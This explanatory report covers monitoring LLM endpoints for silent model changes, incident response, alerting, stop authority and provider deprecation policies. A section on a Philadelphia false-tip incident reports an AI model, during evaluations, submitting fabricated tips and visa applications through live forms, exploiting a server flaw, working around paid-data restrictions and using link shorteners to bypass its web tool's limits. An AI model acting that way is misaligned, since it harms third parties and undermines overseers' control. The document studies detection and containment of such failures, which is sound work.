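A customer who uses border inputs has to find new ones for each endpoint, and perhaps again after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by using the same prompts everywhere. Each check sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how far they have moved from a baseline. The system adds up the evidence over successive checks, much like the sequential test for live refund decisions.

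In trials with hourly checks, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. On live endpoints, the system flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Another host, DeepInfra, varied so much that nearly every check of one model set off an alarm. Alarms that frequent soon become useless, though the customer learns from them that the service is unstable.

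Other recent work tests resellers, which sell access to well-known models and may secretly substitute cheaper ones. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of which model was answering. The check wrongly flagged only about 3% of honest endpoints in a controlled trial, so its errors can't explain most of these failures.

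*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper test that works at normal temperatures. Models asked to choose at random favour some answers over others, and the test checks whether those preferences have changed. Suppose a model picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 reference answers but in only 20 of 50 new ones. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.005. The method does this for five such prompts and combines the results so that a clear difference on one prompt is enough to detect a change. If the other four prompts each give an uninformative 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.025.

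The team tried this on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models in its cost analysis, a test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct over 99.5% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the test's reliability, because 15 of every 16 cases involved a substitute and only the remaining one could produce a false alarm. A 5% false alarm rate would lower the figure by only about 0.3 percentage points, but a customer who tested daily would get about 18 false alarms a year.

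The shop buys directly from its provider, so it could send the same prompts and compare the new answers with its own earlier ones. The study compared resellers with official services rather than one service over time, but the statistical method is the same.

### A changed model and a worse workflow

All these methods can show that a model's answers have changed, but not that they have become worse. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a cheaper open model. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, Qwen scored 42.93% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.61%, so a customer with similar questions might never have noticed the swap. On competition mathematics, Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%, so a customer who needed mathematics would have received much worse answers.

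Other changes may be harmless. In one case from the study of log probabilities, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text.

A workflow can also get worse while the model stays the same. The bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning did not affect Anthropic's API, so a test of the API would not have detected it. The refund shop could also cause a similar problem itself if its order database started writing dates in the American style. The agent might then read a delivery on 5 April as 4 May and approve refunds after the deadline.

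Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the identity check returned the right model every time. Model Equality Testing found differences at all three resellers on some other prompts. Something in the service had evidently changed, but the researchers could not establish what.

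The size of a change is only a rough guide to its effect. On a coding test, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' answers explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. Sometimes the distance was large because two bad versions of a model failed in different ways, with one writing incorrect code and the other producing nonsense.

The shop therefore needs both kinds of test. Running the 400 reference cases every day would cost about $61,000 a year, while a daily test of 250 short requests would cost less than $20. The shop can run the cheap test daily and the reference set whenever the cheap test raises an alarm. With 18 false alarms a year, the extra runs would cost about $3,000. The Monday run should continue regardless, because it can catch harm unrelated to the model.

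After an alarm, the shop should also check the scores for separate groups, such as damaged goods. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) compared several model versions and found that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal declines that overall measures miss.

### What these tests miss

Faults that affect few requests are very hard to catch. When Anthropic's router was misdirecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a border-input check of 15 requests would have had only an 11% chance of including one of them, and one odd answer among 15 would hardly have moved the average distance. In the worst hour, when 16% were misdirected, a check would have included two or three on average, which might still not have been enough to reveal the fault. The shop could pool several weeks of checks to find a small persistent fault, but it would find it late.

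Changes to a model's weights tend to affect its responses to all kinds of prompts. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code and could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A filter or router, however, can change responses to some kinds of prompts without affecting others. Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development work, for example, would presumably have had no effect on the prompt "x". The shop's test prompts should therefore include some about refunds.

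A change can also affect only some customers. Miao and colleagues point out that a dishonest reseller could choose a model based on the customer's service tier, or recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The shop should send its tests from the account its agent uses, mixed in with normal requests.

Hidden reasoning makes it harder to test the first token, because the first token the customer sees may come after thousands that the customer can't see. Chauvin and colleagues had to drop two endpoints for this reason. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says the field for a model's thinking is empty unless the customer asks for summaries. Customers can turn thinking off only at some effort levels. OpenAI offers a reasoning setting of "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra but doesn't list one for GPT-6.1 Sol.

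Even if the shop can turn reasoning off for a test, the agent may still use it for refunds. If the provider cut the reasoning budget, the test would not detect the change, though the agent could do less reasoning on each case. A first-token test can also miss a change that only makes answers shorter.

Finally, a test that calls the model directly skips the harness, so it can't detect a bug in a provider's toolkit for building agents, a broken order lookup, or a mistake in the shop's own prompt. To catch those, the shop has to run test cases through the same harness, tools and settings it uses for real refunds.

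## Who receives the signal and how fast they can act

However good its tests are, the shop keeps losing money from the moment a fault begins until somebody or something stops it. That response time has four parts:

- Detection lasts from the start of the fault until a measurement crosses the threshold.
- Delivery lasts until the recipient notices the alert.
- Decision lasts until the recipient chooses what to do.
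- Execution lasts until the action takes effect.

If the harm accumulates at a steady rate, the total is:

loss = rate of harm × (detection + delivery + decision + execution)

A minute costs the same in any of the four parts, so the shop should shorten whichever part is cheapest to shorten.

### A fast fault and a slow one

An agent that spends $50,000 an hour, like the accounting agent stuck on a corrupted record, will spend $12,500 if a person needs 15 minutes to stop it. Those 15 minutes might consist of one to detect the problem, two to answer the phone, ten to read the log and decide what to do, and two to cut off the agent. If the engineer read the log and decided in one minute instead of ten, the agent would still spend $5,000. If a program blocked the agent's next call after five seconds, the agent would spend about $70.

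If the refund agent's accuracy falls by four points, it makes 80 extra wrong decisions a day, or 1,200 if the fault lasts fifteen days, as one fault in Claude Code did. At $20 each, those decisions cost $24,000, almost twice as much as the accounting agent's 15 minutes. But they cost only about $67 an hour, so a manager who takes an extra 15 minutes to decide adds $17.

Detection takes up most of the response time here. With a test every Monday, a fault that starts at a random moment goes undetected for three and a half days on average, long enough for 280 extra wrong decisions. Testing daily would avoid 240 of them. Getting an answer from the refunds manager within an hour instead of a day would avoid only about 77.

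But running the reference set daily would cost about $1,000 more a week, and 240 wrong decisions cost $4,800, so the extra runs would pay for themselves only if a fault of this size occurred about every five weeks. The shop should start with the much cheaper daily test of the model.

Harm can accelerate, as in a stuck refund run, where each turn costs more than the last. If the harness sent an alert at $5 instead of stopping the run, and an engineer stopped it 15 minutes later, the run would have cost about $108.

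The formula also doesn't fit harm that happens all at once. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong person or a form to a government office, a faster response may not undo it, so the check has to come before the action.

### Which triggers need an automatic stop

The longest response time an organisation can allow is the loss it can accept divided by the rate of harm. With an acceptable loss of $1,000, the accounting agent's owner has 72 seconds, which is too short for anyone to reliably answer a phone, read a log and stop the agent. With the same limit, the refund shop has 15 hours, so an alert at 6 p.m. can wait until 9 a.m. the next day.

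Stopping a system costs money too, so the shop's rule for deciding whether a pause is worthwhile applies here by the hour. If r is the hourly harm from a real fault, p the probability that the fault is real and s the hourly cost of keeping the system stopped, a program should stop the system if:

p × r > s

Deciding all the refund requests by hand costs about $5,000 a day, or $208 an hour. Each lost point of accuracy costs $400 a day, so a four-point fall costs $1,600 a day, and an automatic pause would waste money even if that fall were certain. The two costs are equal at a fall of 12.5 points, to 81.5% accuracy. Below that level, the harness should pause the agent without waiting for anyone.

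| Event | Rate of harm | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent repeats paid calls | $50,000 an hour | A program |
| One refund run is stuck | Over $100 within 20 minutes, and rising | A program |
| Agent is about to do something irreversible | All at once | A program, before the action |
| Refund accuracy falls by four points | $67 an hour | A person, within 15 hours |
| Refund accuracy falls below 81.5% | Over $208 an hour | A program pauses the agent, then a person decides when to restart |
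| Provider announces a change | None until the change | A person, before the date of the change |

The last row replaces the first draft's deadline of two working days after a notice, which could expire after the change had already happened.

### What each recipient can see and stop

A recipient needs both the information to judge an alert and the authority to act on it. In most organisations, different people have these.

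| Recipient | Information available | What the recipient may stop |
|---|---|---|
| A program, such as the harness | The cost, format and type of each action, but usually not whether a decision is right | The next action or the whole run |
| On-call engineer | Logs, errors and spending across all runs | The agent, by switching to the fallback |
| Workflow's owner (the refunds manager) | Test scores, complaints and the number of clerks available | The workflow, for as long as staff can cover for it |
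| Finance | Bills and budgets, often a day or more late | Further spending, such as a budget increase |
| Safety or risk officer | Incidents and test results from several workflows | Any workflow, even if its owner objects |
| Provider | Its own servers and model versions, but not the customer's correct answers | A request, an account or a whole model |
| Regulator | Whatever companies report or the law lets it demand | Use of a system, through a formal order |

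A program works best as the first recipient when it can stop one action and leave the rest of the system running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious, for catching models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a human. The human still has to find out what happened, but doesn't have to hurry because the action has already been blocked.

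Finance is a poor first recipient for alerts about a runaway agent because the bill comes too late, but it is the natural first recipient for alerts about an annual budget. A safety or risk officer is most useful when the workflow's owner has a reason to keep it running. The refunds manager, for example, may have promised savings that a pause would wipe out.

The provider can see faults that no single customer could identify, such as requests going to the wrong servers, but it can't tell that the refund agent has started approving late claims, because it doesn't know the shop's policy. The shop therefore needs its own accuracy triggers. It should also know in advance how to reach the provider's support staff, and have its request logs ready.

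### When nobody answers

An alert needs a second recipient in case the first is asleep. Suppose the shop calls the on-call engineer, then a second engineer after five minutes, then the head of engineering after another five. If each misses one call in ten, and they miss calls independently, all three miss about one alert in 1,000. Assuming independence is optimistic, because all three may be at the same company party or the phone service may be down.

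The three calls together take up to 15 minutes. At $50,000 an hour, the company could spend $12,500 before it learned that nobody would respond. The final step of an escalation should therefore be an action a program can take by itself.

Many alerting systems stop escalating once somebody acknowledges the alert. An engineer can acknowledge an alert at 3 a.m. and fall asleep again, so the countdown to the next escalation should stop only when the engineer records a decision.

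Under the shop's rule for small drops in accuracy, the agent pauses if the refunds manager doesn't decide in time. That now looks expensive, since a pause costs more per hour than the fault. The shop should give the manager's deputy a few hours to decide before the pause takes effect. It should keep the pause as a last resort, because a fault that nobody is looking at could continue for weeks, whereas a pause gives clerks 2,000 extra requests, so they will quickly alert a manager.

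### Too many alerts

People stop responding to alerts when most of them are useless. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded patient monitor alarms in five intensive care units for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors made 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the roughly 12,700 heart-rhythm alarms the team checked, 89% were false.

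Those figures show how many alarms nurses received, but not whether they responded less as a result. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied alert fatigue more directly, among primary care clinicians whose software showed reminders about patients' care. With each additional reminder in a visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, and patients who prompt many reminders may differ from other patients, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole drop.

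The refund agent would produce a manageable 25 or so false alarms a year, about seven from its daily reference test and 18 from the daily test of the model. A company with 20 such workflows would get about 500 a year, or nearly ten a week, in addition to alerts about real faults. If all 20 used the same model, one upstream change could also set off 20 alerts in a morning.

The company can combine alerts that probably have the same cause, and have software repeat a failed test before alerting anyone. It shouldn't wake an engineer each time the harness ends a stuck run, because the harness has already acted. A daily list of stopped runs is enough, with an urgent alert only if there are unusually many.

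Google aims for no more than two incidents per 12-hour shift, because handling one properly, including the follow-up, takes about six hours on average. A team that regularly exceeds such a limit should check whether the alerts are false and, if they are, remove or loosen some triggers.

### Whether one engineer should be able to stop a profitable system

Requiring approval makes the decision to intervene slower. If an engineer takes half an hour to find a director, the accounting agent spends another $25,000. The director will probably know less about the fault than the engineer and may have a bonus that depends on the system's revenue.

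Engineers who have this authority seem more likely to use it too little than too much. Pilots can break off an unstable landing without asking anybody on the ground, yet they do so in only about 3% of cases. Managers will criticize an engineer who loses the company a day's sales over a false alarm, but probably not one who waits ten minutes for more evidence. The authority is therefore of little use unless managers also avoid punishing honest mistakes.

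But an engineer may not know how a stop will affect customers. Suppose an agent takes $100,000 an hour in orders. A needless half-hour stop would delay or lose up to $50,000 in sales, four times what the accounting agent spent in 15 minutes. If an agent schedules ambulances, switching it off could be more dangerous than the fault. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also leave records inconsistent, for example with a refund paid but not entered in the accounts. And anyone who steals the engineer's password can stop the agent too.

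Most of these objections concern how the engineer stops the system. The company can prepare a stop procedure that finishes or reverses the current step and sends new work to a fallback. It can also limit how long one person's decision lasts. For example, one engineer could stop the refund agent for an hour, after which the refunds manager would have to confirm the pause or end it. A mistaken stop would then cost about $208.

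Toyota's factories use a similar compromise. Any worker can pull a cord to report a problem, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area.

A single engineer should have the authority to stop most systems alone, as long as the fallback works. Restarting should take two people, because it is rarely as urgent as stopping and the person who has just fixed a fault tends to be too confident in the repair. If people's safety depends on a system, the engineer should be allowed to switch to the fallback but not to turn everything off.

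### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer.

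An Anthropic model sent police a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it in their records marked as spam, so it had never reached the detectives. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

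Detection took 72 of the 81 days, so it was the worst failure. Anthropic then took nine days to ask the police to ignore the tip, which was a smaller failure of delivery. That still seems long for such a simple message, although Anthropic may have been checking for other cases.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by the time it published its findings on 9 October. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). This restart condition is sensible because it addresses the part that failed, but Anthropic also has to decide what counts as reliable.

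Better monitoring after the fact wouldn't have stopped the tip. According to ABC News, Anthropic had barred the model from buying things, opening or using accounts, giving personal details and sending anything destructive. But it had not banned forms in general, so the model could send the tip without clearly breaking a rule. A hard limit in the harness that blocked every form on a live website would have prevented the tip. Anthropic could still have tested how the model handled forms on copies of websites.

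But faster detection could have prevented later incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that one of Anthropic's testing models submitted a visa application through a public State Department form in May and another 19 in August. The department processed none of them. If Anthropic had noticed the first application within a few weeks and blocked live forms, it would probably have prevented the 19 in August and the false tip.

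Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes other kinds of incident, including cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair, but in Philadelphia it was partly luck, because the tip went to spam for reasons the police haven't explained.

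Detection was slow partly because there were so many records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. That search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and the fourth case, from January, was not discovered until August.

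Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. A program therefore has to read the transcripts first, and its mistakes affect which ones people see.

The larger search found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. Anthropic published that result on 9 September and discovered the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than a break-in. But a search for one kind of harm can easily miss another, even when the evidence has been on file for weeks.

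### Legal deadlines and whom they bind

After Anthropic's disclosures, the White House told AI companies they must report and fix security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the demand. The White House described it as a national security obligation, but according to Aydogan, its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

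State laws set more specific deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, 72 hours to report. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

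Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so neither limits how long detection may take. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip. That would have met California's deadline and missed New York's, but the laws probably wouldn't have applied, because their definitions of a critical incident focus on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The laws also require reports to the state, not to a police department that received a false tip or to a customer whose workflow broke.

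The EU's AI Act reaches more organisations. It imposes duties on deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, if the system is "high-risk". That category includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and education. The main duties concern oversight and response:

- The system's developer must design it so that people can oversee it and interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.
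- The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- The deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay.
- After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the developer immediately, and then the authorities.

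The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short when a problem is detected late. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later, and by then a company that kept logs for only six months might already have deleted the evidence.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

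None of these AI laws sets a deadline for the refund shop, because it doesn't develop frontier models and deciding refunds for shoes is not on the EU's high-risk list. If the shop used a similar agent to screen job applicants in the EU, it would have to follow the deployer rules once they apply. EU data protection law, which is older, may already set a deadline. If the agent sends one shopper's details to another, the shop generally has 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

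## Handling a silent change in a particular workflow

The refund shop now has a cheap daily test of the provider's model, a reference set, and people with the authority to act. In the following incident, it uses all three over two days. Both the shop and the incident are invented.

On Monday the agent decided 376 of the 400 reference cases correctly, as usual. The daily model test passed at 06:00 on Tuesday and failed at 06:00 on Wednesday. The harness then ran the reference set, and the agent got 360 cases right, or 90%. A second run gave 361. Both scores were below the alarm limit of 370, so at 06:50 the harness alerted the refunds manager and the on-call engineer.

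At 90% the agent makes 80 extra wrong decisions a day, which cost the shop about $67 an hour. A pause costs $208 an hour, so the agent kept running while people looked for the cause.

### Ruling out the shop's own changes

At 08:30 the engineer compared the agent's current prompts, tools, settings and harness with the versions saved on Monday, and found one difference. On Tuesday afternoon a colleague had added a paragraph about gift cards to the refund policy that the agent reads. The engineer suspected this paragraph because of the timing, so they restored Monday's versions and ran the reference set again for $168. The score was 361, so the paragraph had not caused the fall.

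The shop's data could still have changed, for example if the order database had started returning dates in a new format. To check, the engineer used the harness's saved reference runs, which contain the full text of each run, including what each tool returned. The engineer took 16 cases that had always passed before but had failed that morning, and sent the provider the exact text and settings from Monday's final decision five times for each case. Of the 80 replies, 66 were wrong. Because the input was identical, the cause had to be on the provider's side. The 80 calls cost about $5.50.

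A reference set can also go out of date in a way that looks like an upstream change. The shop normally gives shoppers 30 days to return goods, and the reference cases are past requests. If the harness gave the agent today's date, each week more of those requests would count as late, and the agent would refuse them. The harness has to give the agent the date each request was originally made.

### Containing the damage

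At 08:45, without waiting for a diagnosis, the refunds manager had the harness send every refund above $200 to staff. These make up 5% of requests, or 100 a day, and deciding them by hand costs $250 a day. This avoids only about four extra mistakes a day, but each could cost $200 or more.

By 11:00 the engineer had read the 16 cases and found that 14 were late claims for goods that had arrived damaged. The shop accepts these for 90 days, but the agent was refusing them after 30. The manager replaced the $200 rule with one that sent staff every request made more than 30 days after delivery, because software can read a delivery date but can't reliably tell whether a shopper is describing damage. These requests make up 8% of the total, or 160 a day, and cost $400 a day to decide. The new rule avoids 70 wrong refusals a day, which would have cost $1,400.

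The agent had also handled about 190 late claims since Tuesday's good test. Clerks redid these decisions, which cost about $480, and wrote to the shoppers whom the agent had wrongly refused. A shop can reverse a refusal fairly easily, but if the agent had been approving bad claims instead, the manager should have held payments before looking for the cause.

### Comparing old and new answers

The score fell by 16 cases, but 32 results changed:

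| | Right on Wednesday | Wrong on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Right on Monday | 352 | 24 |
| Wrong on Monday | 8 | 16 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for before-and-after results, uses only the cases that changed. If the model were the same on both days, a case would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so about 16 would go each way. Let b be the number of newly wrong cases and c the number of newly right ones:

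statistic = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (24 − 8)²/32 = 8.0

Each changed case moves b − c up or down by 1, like a coin toss, so the variance of b − c is the number of tosses, b + c. The observed difference of 16 is about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 200 comparisons (p ≈ 0.005). An exact coin-toss calculation gives p ≈ 0.007.

If the engineer had compared the two percentages as though they came from different cases, p would have been 0.037. That is much weaker evidence, because the comparison ignores the fact that 368 cases came out the same.

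The shop already knew that chance typically moves its score by about three cases, so it hardly needed a test to take a fall of 16 seriously. McNemar's test is most useful to an organisation with only one saved run. The saved run should be the most recent routine one rather than the best one, because almost any run looks bad compared with an unusually good one.

The lists of cases helped the engineer more than the p-value did. All eight newly right cases were among the 48 that had always varied from run to run, and so were eight of the newly wrong ones. These cancelled out, so the whole fall came from the 16 newly wrong cases that used to pass every time.

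### Choosing a repair

The engineer sent a named contact at the provider the model name, the time window, the identifiers of the 80 replayed requests, and both sets of answers with shoppers' details removed. In 2025 Anthropic had trouble reproducing its users' complaints, partly because of privacy rules, so an example the provider can rerun should help a lot. But the shop couldn't count on a quick reply, and the provider might consider the new behaviour an improvement.

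The easiest repair was to revise the prompt. Under the policy, the agent had to refuse returns more than 30 days after delivery, but a later sentence allowed 90 days for damaged goods. The old model had treated the later sentence as an exception, while the changed model applied the 30-day rule to all returns. The engineer combined the two rules into one sentence, and the agent scored 375 and 373 on the next two runs.

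A prompt can fit the reference cases and still fail on live requests. The clerks were now deciding every late claim by hand, which gave the engineer new cases with known answers. By 11:00 on Thursday they had decided 160, and the revised agent's decisions matched theirs on 151.

If the new prompt had failed, the shop could have tried an earlier snapshot of the model. Switching takes minutes if the provider still serves one, but it wouldn't help if the fault was in a router or filter that all the provider's models share.

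The shop also had another provider's model ready as a fallback. Suppose it scores 92% and costs $0.55 per run. Compared with leaving the faulty agent alone, switching to it would prevent 40 wrong decisions a day, saving $800, but add $260 to the daily bill. The net gain of $540 is smaller than the $1,000 the shop gained by sending late claims to clerks.

Prompts also don't always transfer well. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse than the older model on internal benchmarks, even after the customer had revised the prompts. Another reported the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These are only two complaints, without published data, but customers can't assume that a newer model will do their particular job better.

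Self-hosting, which means running an open-weight model on computers the shop controls, gives the most stability because nobody else can reroute requests, add a filter or retire the model. But DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, so the weights alone take up 276 gigabytes at four bits each. If a suitable server rented for $25 an hour, two of them (one as a spare) would cost $1,200 a day, compared with the $840 the shop pays now. The shop would also need engineers to run the servers, who could cause silent changes of their own by updating the serving software.

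For open-weight models, a cheaper compromise is to use a host that identifies each version by a hash of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate keeps old versions available under their hashes, so a customer could go back to the exact files it had tested. The customer still depends on Replicate to stay in business and keep offering those versions at an acceptable price.

### Restarting and setting a new baseline

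The shop's first draft required a score of 94% or better before normal operation could resume. That was a bad condition, because 94% is the agent's average and a healthy agent would fail it over 40% of the time. The shop used these conditions instead:

- The agent gets at least 370 reference cases right in two consecutive runs.
- It gets at least 15 of the 16 newly failing cases right in both runs.
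- It agrees with the clerks on at least 144 of 160 fresh late claims.
- The engineer and the refunds manager both approve the restart.

A healthy agent would meet the first condition about 96% of the time, while one whose accuracy was still 91% would meet it about once in 1,000 attempts. The agent resumed handling late claims at 14:00 on Thursday, and for the next week clerks checked 20 of its late-claim decisions each day.

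The shop then ran the reference set eight more times, for $1,344, to learn which cases the changed model reliably got right. It also recorded a new baseline for the daily model test, which would otherwise have raised an alarm every morning. It kept the old prompt and the old results in case the provider later undid the change.

A series of new baselines can hide a gradual decline, so the refunds manager should have to approve any lower baseline in writing, and the absolute threshold should stay the same.

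### What the shop needed beforehand

The engineer could rule out the shop's own changes in a morning only because the harness had been keeping records. For each run, it should save:

- the full conversation, including what the tools returned
- the model name it requested and the name the provider returned
- all the settings, such as the reasoning effort
- the versions of the prompt, the policy and the harness.

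A full set of reference conversations takes up about 40 megabytes, so storing it costs almost nothing. The shop should delete live conversations on a schedule because they contain personal data.

The shop should keep these records on its own systems. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would shut down its evaluation tool and stored prompts on 30 November 2026. A customer who kept a reference set only in that tool would have had to move it or lose a way to detect changes in OpenAI's models.

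A fallback model that nobody uses may not be available in an emergency. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer reports that a new project got an error when it called the model before the official shutdown date. Google's cloud platform blocks new access to a model one month before the model retires. The shop can avoid this by sending 20 real requests a day to the fallback, which also keeps the fallback's accuracy figures up to date.

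The shop needs a backup for its contact at the provider and should write to both people before it has a problem. A customer that spends $300,000 a year may get only a support queue, in which case it should find out how long an answer takes.

### When the incident is harder

Sometimes the old version no longer exists, so the shop can still compare new answers with saved ones but can't switch back. Providers handle requests to retired models differently. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google has often redirected them to a newer model. On 1 December 2026 it started sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

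Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a redirect is worse for customers than a shutdown, because a shutdown causes obvious errors on the first day, while a redirected request still gets an answer, from a different model at a different price. For the refund agent, a shutdown is usually worse. Without a fallback, it would cost the shop $208 an hour, and a replacement model would lose more than that only if accuracy fell by over 12.5 points. Firerun's argument is stronger for jobs such as checking drug doses, where a wrong answer can be much worse than none. A redirect can also break some workflows outright, because the new model rejects certain settings that the old one accepted.

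Replacing a model can also affect spending. Google is sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces Google's warning that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, at the same price per token. An agent already near its spending cap could start hitting the cap even if its answers improved.

**One group does worse while the average improves.** Suppose a change makes 20 reference cases newly right and 12 newly wrong. The score rises to 384, or 96%, and no alarm goes off. But suppose 40 of the cases come from small businesses, and nine of these are newly wrong while none are newly right. The agent now gets 29 of the 40 right instead of 38. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.004 for that group, low enough to take seriously even if the shop checks ten groups.

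On live requests, small businesses would get 45 more wrong decisions a day, even though the shop's total number of wrong decisions would fall by 40. The shop could keep the improvement for everyone else and send the 200 daily small-business requests to clerks, which would cost $500 and avoid mistakes that would cost $900. If the group were defined by something like nationality, treating it worse might also be illegal, even if the average result was good.

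**The change is a safety fix.** Suppose some shoppers have learned to hide instructions in their messages that make the agent approve any refund, and the provider adds a filter to block such messages. The filter also blocks honest shoppers who paste in the shop's own emails. The reference set contains no attacks, so the lower score reflects the honest messages the filter blocks but not the attacks it stops. If the shop moved to an older or unfiltered model, it might recover its 94% but also start approving fraudulent refunds.

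The shop should send blocked requests to staff and add some attacks to its reference set. It should also ask the provider whether the change was a safety fix. The provider can confirm this without publishing details that would help attackers.

**The fallback depends on the same provider.** Suppose each of two models is faulty on 2% of days. If their faults are independent, both are faulty on 0.04% of days, or about once in seven years. If half the faults affect everything the provider serves, both are faulty on at least 1% of days, or three or four days a year. A second snapshot from the same company is therefore a poor fallback when the fault is in the company's router or filters. The same model on another company's cloud is better, though a flaw in the weights would affect both. The shop should also check which models its software suppliers use, since a product with a different brand may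 run on the same model.

### What providers promise

Customers can ask a provider for advance notice, fixed versions, a record of changes, and compensation. The published terms mostly cover notice:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised notice | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | At least 60 days for publicly released models | At least two weeks for previews; two weeks before a "latest" alias moves |
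| A recent case | GPT-4.1: three months | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Gemini 4 Argon: two weeks |
| After the date | Requests fail | Requests fail | Requests often go to a newer model |

OpenAI's promise is the most generous, but it has an exception for safety and compliance, and OpenAI's shutdown schedule doesn't always match the promise. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months later. Both appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. It also publishes machine-readable shutdown dates, so the shop's harness could check them every morning.

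Anthropic also gives an earliest expected retirement date for each model, usually a year after release. It gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year and a day after release and retired the model two months later. A customer who started on release day could use it for about 14 months. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

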